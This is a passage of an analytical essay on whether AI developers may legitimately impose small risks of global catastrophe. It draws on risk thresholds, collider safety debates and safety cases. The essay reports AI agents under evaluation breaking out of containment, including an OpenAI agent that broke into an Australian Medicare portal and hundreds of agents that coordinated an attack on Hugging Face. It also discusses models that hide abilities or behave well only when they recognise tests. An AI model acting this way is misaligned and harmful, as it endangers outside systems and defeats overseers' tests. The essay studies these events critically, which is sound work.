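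A defender of the developer could say that the absence of a licence is itself a public decision. An elected president considered the question and chose a voluntary scheme, and Americans who dislike that can vote for somebody else. This gives the developer some authority, at least over Americans. But deciding that companies may release models without a licence is very different from deciding that a particular model's risk is acceptable. Parliament authorised a particular refinery at Milford Haven. In the example deployment, no public official need have seen the one-in-a-million figure, let alone accepted it on anyone's behalf.

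### People outside the regulator's jurisdiction

Suppose Congress did create a regulator with the power to refuse a release. The United States has about 340 million people, a little over 4% of the world's population, so about 340 of the example deployment's 8,000 expected deaths would be American. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the risk would cost Americans $3.4 billion and the whole world $80 billion. If the release were worth $50 billion to Americans and nothing to anyone else, a regulator that counted only Americans' interests would approve it, while one that counted everyone's would refuse.

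A defender might reply that states routinely endanger foreigners, usually without asking them. France's nuclear plant at Cattenom is about ten kilometres from Luxembourg, whose government has repeatedly asked France to close it. Yet few people conclude from this that every French reactor near a border is illegitimate.

They might still think that Luxembourg is entitled to complain and get an answer. In a similar case, sulphur fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which held Canada responsible and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The farmers could not vote in Canada, but their own government pressed their case and won. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which would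 be hard to produce for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Druzin and his colleagues try to fill this gap by arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm. If they are right, the farmer's government could tell the United States that it has a legal duty to regulate the developer. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires. A duty to regulate also would not settle how much risk a regulator may allow.

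States endanger foreigners, but this is easiest to defend when the foreigners' government knows about the danger and can do something about it. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows to what extent this was true when the danger came from an AI company.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The timeline below comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

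| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
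| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The public found out about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI did not record it for the first 54 days, then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The government had OpenAI's email for 14 days before announcing the breach. During those two weeks, an official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent.

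OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and that the information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". Because the damage was small, the breach is poor evidence about catastrophe, but it is a good test of who can demand an explanation when a company in one country endangers people in another.

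Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could make demands of OpenAI. He conveyed the country's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and publicly criticised the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). A parliamentary committee already investigating AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

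Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. Asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Albanese's ability to demand an answer therefore depended on OpenAI first telling his government about the breach.

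Australians had much more power over their own government than over OpenAI. Fatima Payman, a senator, asked for the official correspondence, and the minister tabled it in parliament. The public then learned that the email had sat unread and that the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Nobody in Australia obtained OpenAI's internal correspondence in the same way, so there is no comparable record of what happened inside the company between 12 August and 10 September.

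The company's conduct improved. By the time of the hearing, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for binding rules on all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include controlling security throughout development, allowing independent evaluation, and reporting incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties".

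These plans show how people outside a developer's home country could get some control over it. Australia can set conditions for doing business with Australians, even though Australians can't vote in American elections. The government hasn't published a draft law yet, and the approach has two limits. A company that sold nothing in Australia would apparently escape the rules, though its agents could still break into Australian computers. And a poor country with few paying customers would have much less to bargain with, so if the farmer lives in one, his government may not even be able to get a developer to send a strategy officer.

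Fear of punishment may also keep companies from disclosing incidents, so the parliamentary committee wanted to restrict how officials may use voluntary disclosures in enforcement against the companies that made them. That could be sensible for the public as a whole, but the people whom a company had endangered would give up part of their remedy to find out what it did.

### People who cannot opt out

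The farmer can do nothing to reduce his exposure to the example deployment, whereas someone who fears a nearby reactor can move away, though she may have to give up her job and home.

The reply is that public authority exists for this kind of case, where one decision has to cover everyone. Citizens can't opt out of their country's nuclear weapons either.

This is a good defence of a public body that approves the release, but not of a developer that proceeds without public approval. A company has some reason to treat people well if they can leave, but people who can't leave need some other influence over the decision. A citizen who fears nuclear weapons at least has a vote. The farmer has neither a vote on the release nor a way to avoid it, so the reply strengthens the case for a public decision.

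### Evidence in the developer's hands

Most of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from its developer, which trains the model, runs most of the tests and keeps the records. A government that has to rely on the developer's account of the risk isn't really judging the risk for itself.

Drug companies also run most of the trials on their own products, but a drug regulator can require the full results, reject the application, and learn from thousands of doctors if patients fall ill afterwards. A regulator with similar powers over AI could do much of this. However, the Medicare breach suggests that the imbalance between companies and regulators is greater for AI. Australia's systems failed to detect the agent. OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of runs, and its continuing review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised chips. Few governments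 could do that work themselves, even if OpenAI gave them all the data.

The imbalance also affects how much weight the public's acceptance should carry. Suppose 70% of people surveyed accepted the example deployment, and nearly all of them had learned about it from the company's advertising or chatbot. The critical theory principle gives a reason to discount the result, because the company needed their acceptance and had helped to create it.

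Williams's principle doesn't directly apply to this case, because it concerns coercive power and nobody forces people to believe an advertisement. Williams also admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. One reasonable test is whether people would still accept the risk after learning how they came to accept it. Someone might well change her mind on discovering that the company had left out its worst test results, but she might not if she had also read an independent evaluation.

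Governments can also come to depend on developers. The Straits Times describes the Australian government as keen for American AI companies to invest in the country. A minister who wants a new data centre may find a safety case more convincing than he otherwise would. The same problem arises with chemical works and car factories, and the usual remedy is to separate the regulator from the department that seeks investment.

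### Whether the public accepts the risk

If developers can't show that a legitimate authority has accepted the risk, they might try to show that the public has. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Under these conditions, even a perfect safety case wouldn't be enough on its own. The letter doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement.

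The available surveys suggest that this support doesn't exist yet. Around the same time, the institute polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation. The Straits Times reports that in an August 2026 survey in Australia by JWS Research, 44% of people saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure. The newspaper gives no sample size.

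Neither result shows whether people would accept a particular release. The Australian figures are about AI in general, and someone can regard cars as a risk and still drive one. The American wording is closer to the question, but "proved safe" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have meant no risk at all, which no safety case could establish, while others may have meant safe in the way air travel is, and might accept a one-in-a-million risk. A more useful survey would state the probability of a catastrophe, how many people could die and who would benefit, then ask whether respondents accepted the release.

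Even that survey would be weaker than a vote, because respondents answer in a few minutes, hear no opposing arguments and know that nothing depends on what they say. Surveys are still useful, because a developer can hardly claim to be doing what everyone wants if most people in its own country say they don't want the technology yet.

### When nobody may be left to hear a justification

Political authority is easier to accept when people can revisit its decisions. Williams says that a state has to keep solving the first political question as circumstances change. A government that licenses an unsafe refinery can close it later, and voters can punish the ministers responsible. The worst outcome of the example deployment would leave no government or voters to correct the mistake.

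A defender could answer that this outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance, and that in every other case people will be alive to question the developer and the officials who approved its plans. Governments with nuclear weapons also make decisions that could leave almost nobody to hold them to account, and many people think those governments are legitimate.

That is true, but the people who survive would be questioning a release that had turned out well. They could make the next release safer, but they could not help those who would have died if this one had gone badly. The developer therefore has to fully justify the release beforehand, to people who can still refuse it. Most present laws depend on incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. New York's 72-hour deadline could be very useful after a small accident that warns of a larger one, but it would be useless if the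 first serious incident killed everyone.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it first appears, because many people in countries without them think it unjust that a few governments can destroy the rest of the world. They might also think it unjust for a few companies to have that power.

### Unchecked power as domination

A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but she still depends on his goodwill, because nothing stops him from changing his mind. Philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, call this domination. They hold that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not anyone uses it.

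Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm apply this idea to risk in "Dominating Risk Impositions" (2022). They argue that exposing people to a risk can be wrong because it involves domination, even if nobody comes to harm, so they don't need to show that risk is itself a harm. On this view, the problem is that someone else can decide how much danger a person faces without having to answer to that person.

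Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) make a similar argument about AI. Using Hansson's three roles, they argue that anyone who is exposed to a risk but has no part in the decision depends on those who make it, and so risks being dominated by them. One of their examples is a robotaxi, which can injure people who had no say in how it drives.

In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, California suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers. The city's pedestrians had never agreed to Cruise's safety standards, but a public body could check the company on their behalf by taking its cars off the road. The example deployment has no permit that a regulator could suspend.

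Douglas and colleagues argue that decision-makers' ethical responsibilities towards the people who depend on them can prevent dependence from becoming domination. A republican would probably add that somebody must be able to enforce those responsibilities, since a kind master may also feel responsible for his slaves. OpenAI's senior leaders can veto a training run and may do so conscientiously, but the farmer would depend on their consciences much as a slave depends on his master's.

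One objection is that domination seems to be everywhere, since any passer-by with a kitchen knife could kill a stranger and any driver could swerve onto the pavement. But the law already checks these powers. Drivers need a licence, and a passer-by who killed someone would go to prison. Neither could escape punishment because the victim lived abroad. A developer also faces some checks, including lawsuits, reporting rules and possible government orders. The dispute is then about whether those checks are strong enough for a power to endanger everyone. Checks that rely on punishment afterwards would not work against a catastrophe that left nobody to carry out the punishment.

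On the republican view, even a very small risk can involve domination, because the developer chooses how large the risk is. A one-in-a-million chance of death interferes very little with the farmer's life, and he may never think about it. But a company that accepted one in a million this year could accept one in a thousand next year to release a better product sooner, and the farmer would have no more influence over the second decision than over the first. A safety case describes how the company has used its power on this occasion but does not limit that power.

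If this is right, meeting the farmer's complaint requires a body that can inspect the evidence, stop the release and answer to him, rather than the consent of 8 billion people. An American regulator could do this for Americans. For the farmer, though, it would move the decision from a foreign company to a foreign government, and he can't control either. The American government might be more careful with his life, and his own government could find it easier to negotiate with. But he would have a real check on the power to endanger him only if his own government could also inspect the evidence and object before the release, and if he had some influence over that government.

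## Whether a safety case can show that the risk is low enough

A regulator with the power to stop a release would still have to judge the developer's evidence. Nearly every view discussed so far allows some risk if it is small enough, but the one-in-a-million figure in the example deployment was only an assumption. In practice, somebody has to decide how small the risk must be, and then whether a safety case can show that it is that small.

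### Limits for accidents with many deaths

HSE proposes a separate criterion for large industrial accidents, under which the risk of killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The criterion grew out of a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to hazardous industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

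The criterion doesn't cover global catastrophes, but one way to extend it, purely as an illustration, is to keep the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths constant:

$$\frac{1}{5{,}000}\times\frac{50}{8\times10^{9}}=1.25\times10^{-12}.$$

That is about 1 in 800 billion a year. If the example deployment's exposure lasted a year, its risk would be 800,000 times this limit.

The exact figure deserves little weight. HSE warns that its criterion might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a football stadium, let alone human extinction. The calculation also assumes that killing 8 billion people at once is as bad as killing them separately. Someone who thinks it is much worse could make the limit inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, which gives about 1 in 130 quintillion.

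Even the original criterion is less strict than it appears. In its guidance for major hazard sites, HSE says its policy is not to enforce risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people who might die at once. Instead, it expects operators to adopt cheap precautions voluntarily and to make larger improvements as old equipment wears out.

### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists have already had to argue that an experiment would not destroy the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

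Brookhaven's director convened four physicists to study the danger, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and found no reason to delay.

The four physicists also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions similar to those planned at RHIC. If such collisions often produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, argued similarly from how often stars explode. It calculated that the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

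In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent, a Cambridge physicist, multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If so, the bound alone was not reassuring enough.

Under the Brookhaven physicists' most cautious assumptions, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of their paper, the figure was 1 in 10,000, and they described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent criticised it, and wrote that they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had relied partly on the original version when it authorised the experiment. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have it reauthorised.

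The figure of 120 deaths from RHIC comes from an upper bound, which is the largest risk that the evidence allows, so Kent was not predicting those deaths. The true risk could be zero, as the accepted theory implied. But he thought anyone relying on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large.

The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's small risks might agree. But if the total doesn't matter, a risk of one in 50 million is no worse when it threatens everyone than when it threatens one person, which is hard to believe.

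Kent also derived his own limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of certain accidents that would typically kill a handful of people. Extending that to the whole population gave a limit of about 1 in a quadrillion a year, over 1,000 times stricter than the figure based on Canvey Island. Including future generations made it 10 million times stricter again. Since two British rules can lead to such different answers, a regulator can't use either to set an exact limit. The risk from the example deployment far exceeds both limits.

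Some people in the collider debate preferred to compare man-made risks with natural ones. They argued that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is perhaps 1 in a billion per year, so a smaller risk from an experiment is acceptable. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The farmer could make the same objection to a developer that compared the risk from its model with the risk from an asteroid.

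RHIC's defenders claimed that the risk was negligible. A better defence would have been that the experiment's benefits justified the risk, which requires different evidence. Kent accepted that the experiment might lead to discoveries that saved many lives.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The same fears returned with a larger machine, CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that it would create a black hole and cause a disaster. Even a correct calculation may rest on a wrong theory, and the chance of that is vastly greater than $10^{-40}$.

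Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. A risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe, $X$, on the assumption that its argument, $A$, is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

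Now suppose the example deployment's safety case might be unsound. Again, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, but a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then

$$10^{-6}\times0.999+0.01\times0.001\approx 11\times10^{-6},$$

or about 11 in a million. Expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 88,000. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the risk now costs $110 per person, so a release that looked worthwhile at $10 per person may no longer be. The release would also cross a moral threshold of 1 in 500,000 that it had seemed to meet.

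With those assumptions about flaws, the developer gains very little by making its headline figure smaller:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 in a million | 880,000 |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 88,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 80,000 |
| $10^{-40}$ | 10 in a million | 80,000 |

The overall risk would fall below the illustrative limit of 1 in 800 billion only if the chance that the developer's argument was flawed were less than 1 in 8 billion. Nobody can honestly claim that much confidence in an argument about a new technology.

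The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would be 1.1 in a million, and the chance of an error in the argument would hardly matter. Such a low figure is plausible for dropping a pencil, because nobody can describe how a falling pencil might destroy the world. A developer writes a safety case because it can describe ways its system might cause a disaster, so the figure is less plausible for that system.

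A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were checked as carefully as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though staff know that a mistake could kill a patient.

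Mistakes can occur in the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.

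The collider arguments had flaws too. The CERN group's analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the group had calculated. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else. They corrected the argument and, fortunately, still found a very low risk.

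When a risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so most large errors in the estimate will have hidden a larger risk. This is a reply to the objection that errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low, which is true in general.

Another objection is that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost everything. A stranger could demand money and threaten to kill trillions of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely he is to do this, a large enough number of victims could make paying him seem worthwhile. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply doesn't work against a developer who claims a risk of one in a million. A better reply, from Ord and colleagues, is that when an action has no plausible way of destroying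 the world, doing it and not doing it seem equally likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the example deployment's overall risk returns to almost exactly one in a million. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took a similar approach. It argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that if they didn't, they still couldn't cause harm in the way critics feared, and that if they could, astronomers would have seen such black holes destroy dense stars.

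Safeguards for AI may be less independent than they look. A developer might argue that its model has no harmful goals, and that a monitoring system would catch the model if it did. Both arguments could fail if the model behaved well only because it had recognised the tests. If one flaw in ten defeats both arguments, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk is two in a million.

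### How risks add up over many releases

Even if every safety case is perfectly sound, small risks add up. Suppose companies release 100 models, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100}\approx 1\text{ in }10{,}000.$$

This amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If each release carried the larger risk of 11 in a million, the total risk would be about 1 in 900.

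The CERN group wrongly suggested that its bound of 1 in 50 million on the risk over ten years meant that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that if the risk were equal to that bound, running RHIC for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

One solution is to set a single risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among releases. If society would accept a total risk of 1 in a million, each of 100 equally risky releases could carry no more than 1 in 100 million. But this requires an authority that can count every company's releases, including those from other countries, and it makes the evidence for each release even harder to obtain.

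The risk may also differ between releases. The hundredth model might be much more dangerous than the first because it is more capable, or safer because engineers learned from the previous 99. Adding up equal risks is therefore a simplification, but it is a better guide than treating every release as if it were the only one.

### What AI developers claim and what they can measure

In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by the probability and severity of harm, or in other ways, such as by a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that limits on risk itself were better in principle, but that risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model. It recommended using risk limits to help set capability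 limits, and relying mainly on the capability limits.

Risk is much easier for a regulator to assess in aviation than in AI. American rules aim to keep the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing below one in a billion per flight-hour. To estimate that chance, engineers can test parts separately and study decades of flights. AI developers have no similar record for catastrophes, and a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

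Koessler and colleagues also noted that a risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set these limits, which fits the argument that a company should not decide alone how much danger other people face. Even a limit set by regulators would be of little use if the company could choose the assumptions behind its estimate.

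In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' safety policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They found that none of the policies specified how much residual risk was acceptable or provided for estimating its probability. They also objected that companies treated the abilities they had found as the only abilities a model had. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test might still show the ability after better prompting or further training.

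Some of those policies are now out of date. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now produces risk reports. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found no stable scientific consensus, and thought some industry practices might undermine established risk management methods. They warned that an area may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe them.

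Companies' recent statements about particular models often rate capabilities in words. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the models and their tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. These ratings help a company choose safeguards, but they don't estimate how likely a person is to die because of the model.

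Testing alone could hardly produce that number. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than one in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million uses without a single failure, because

$$(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx0.05.$$

A company can run millions of tests, but they have to resemble the situations the model will face after release, including deliberate attacks. Collman and colleagues add that a capable model might hide its abilities during tests. The company therefore has to argue that good behaviour in testing will continue after release, and that argument may be flawed.

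Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases depend too heavily on tests of a finished model. They compare this with aerospace, where a plane's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on testing. They would start the safety case before training and keep revising it until the developer retires the system. This should expose some dangers earlier, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and engineers don't yet know how to design a frontier model's behaviour as precisely as they design a wing.

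### Tests that reached outsiders

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a very rare disaster against smaller, more common accidents. If an argument implies that small accidents should almost never happen and they keep happening, the argument is probably flawed. Events in the summer of 2026 allowed this kind of check on one assumption developers often rely on, that a model under test cannot affect anyone outside the test.

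In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had believed that the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation were isolated, but METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

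On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. The company had misconfigured the evaluations, so models that were meant to be in an exercise could reach real systems. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

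These accidents make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw look optimistic, because two leading companies were each mistaken about whether their tests were contained, and Anthropic's mistake went back months. None of the accidents came close to a global catastrophe, and they don't prove that any particular safety case was wrong. If the chance of a flaw in the example deployment's safety case were 1 in 10, with the other numbers unchanged, the overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths.

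A developer could reply that these were failures of test environments, which it can repair, and that a released model has different safeguards. It could also say that other industries became safe by finding such mistakes while they were small. Both points are fair. Repairs make the same mistake less likely to happen again, but they don't reveal which other assumptions are false.

The incidents also show how rare failures add up when systems run very often. OpenAI has since searched the records of billions of runs, and California mentions some 80 incidents in its lawsuit. The two figures may not cover the same period, but if 80 runs out of 2 billion had gone wrong, the failure rate would be 1 in 25 million. That rate would look excellent in a safety case, even though the failures might still have affected outsiders 80 times.

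### Whether an explicit argument is better than none

Defenders of safety cases can accept nearly all of this. A company that releases a model without a safety case still assumes that the risk is acceptable, but nobody else can see why. Once the company writes its argument down, a reviewer can find a weak step, ask for better evidence or reject the conclusion. Similarly, Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their numerical estimates even if they are guesses, partly so that other people can disprove them.

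*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and experts often have to estimate probabilities from qualitative judgements. When doing nothing also has consequences, decision-makers have to use the evidence they have.

The collider debate supports the defenders too. Kent could identify the misleading reassurance, and Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the argument from the Earth's survival, only because the physicists had published their reasoning. A bare statement that RHIC was safe would have been harder to refute. But Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper in April 2003. Publishing an argument can help others find its mistakes, but somebody still has to reconsider the decision that relied on the argument.

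According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made.

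In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the safety case had missed serious dangers that careful work would have found.

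One safeguard is to assign someone to attack the argument. Kent recommended this for colliders in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the possible result is a global catastrophe. OpenAI's written dissents serve the same purpose for training runs. Kent also wanted the debate to involve experts with no stake in the experiment, and by that standard the dissents would be more convincing if the critic worked outside OpenAI.

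Defenders of safety cases are right that an explicit argument is usually better than an implicit one, but a decision that could kill everyone should meet a higher standard than that. A safety case might show that one release is safer than another, that a known danger has a good safeguard, or that the developer has not yet done enough. With current evidence, it can't credibly show that the overall risk of extinction is as low as one in a million, let alone 1 in 800 billion.

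Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally expects operators to follow established good practice, but recognises that there may be none for hazards that are new or poorly understood. It also treats some activities as intolerable because they are so hard to control that nobody could be confident any precaution would work. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine on these grounds, since it causes cancer and is very hard to contain. The regulator did not have to calculate exactly how many people it would kill. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a release without having to prove that the developer's safeguards would fail.

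## Whether the risk from competitors changes the complaint

A regulator that refuses one company's release may leave the market to a company outside its reach. Developers similarly argue that if they hold back, somebody less careful will release a model instead, so their own release adds little risk and may even reduce it. The farmer would then seem to have little to complain about, because he would be in at least as much danger if the developer did nothing.

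### Safe compared with what

Suppose the developer in the example deployment has one rival, whose model would carry a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

| Who releases a model | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The developer only | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| The rival only | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Both | About 4 in a million | About 32,000 |

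If the developer's release keeps the rival out of the market, it lowers expected deaths from 24,000 to 8,000. Compared with nobody releasing a model, it raises them from zero to 8,000. A safety case's claim that the release doesn't increase the danger could therefore be true against one baseline and false against the other, even though the model, the tests and the safeguards are the same.

People often put the argument as "someone else will do it anyway", but that isn't enough here. If the rival releases its model whatever happens, the world ends up with both models, and the developer has added the full 8,000 expected deaths. The developer has to show that its own release makes the rival's less likely. Let $r$ be the developer's risk and $R$ the rival's. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival releases its model if the developer holds back, and $q$ the chance if the developer goes ahead. Going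 ahead lowers the total risk only if

$$r<(p-q)R.$$

In this example, going ahead must lower the chance of the rival's release by more than 33 percentage points to prevent more expected deaths than it causes. If going ahead lowered that chance from 90% to 80%, it would prevent 2,400 expected deaths and cause 8,000. The rival might also hurry to release its own model in response, which would make $q$ larger than $p$.

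The developer could instead make the rival's model safer, perhaps by publishing safety research that it can do only with its own frontier model. If the rival is certain to go ahead, that research would have to cut the risk from the rival's model by more than a third to make up for the risk from the developer's model.

The argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives terrorists all the help they need to design a pathogen, a second model with the same abilities adds hardly any risk. But if the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control, every new model adds another chance of that happening.

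### How the argument entered company policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment didn't depend on what Anthropic's rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

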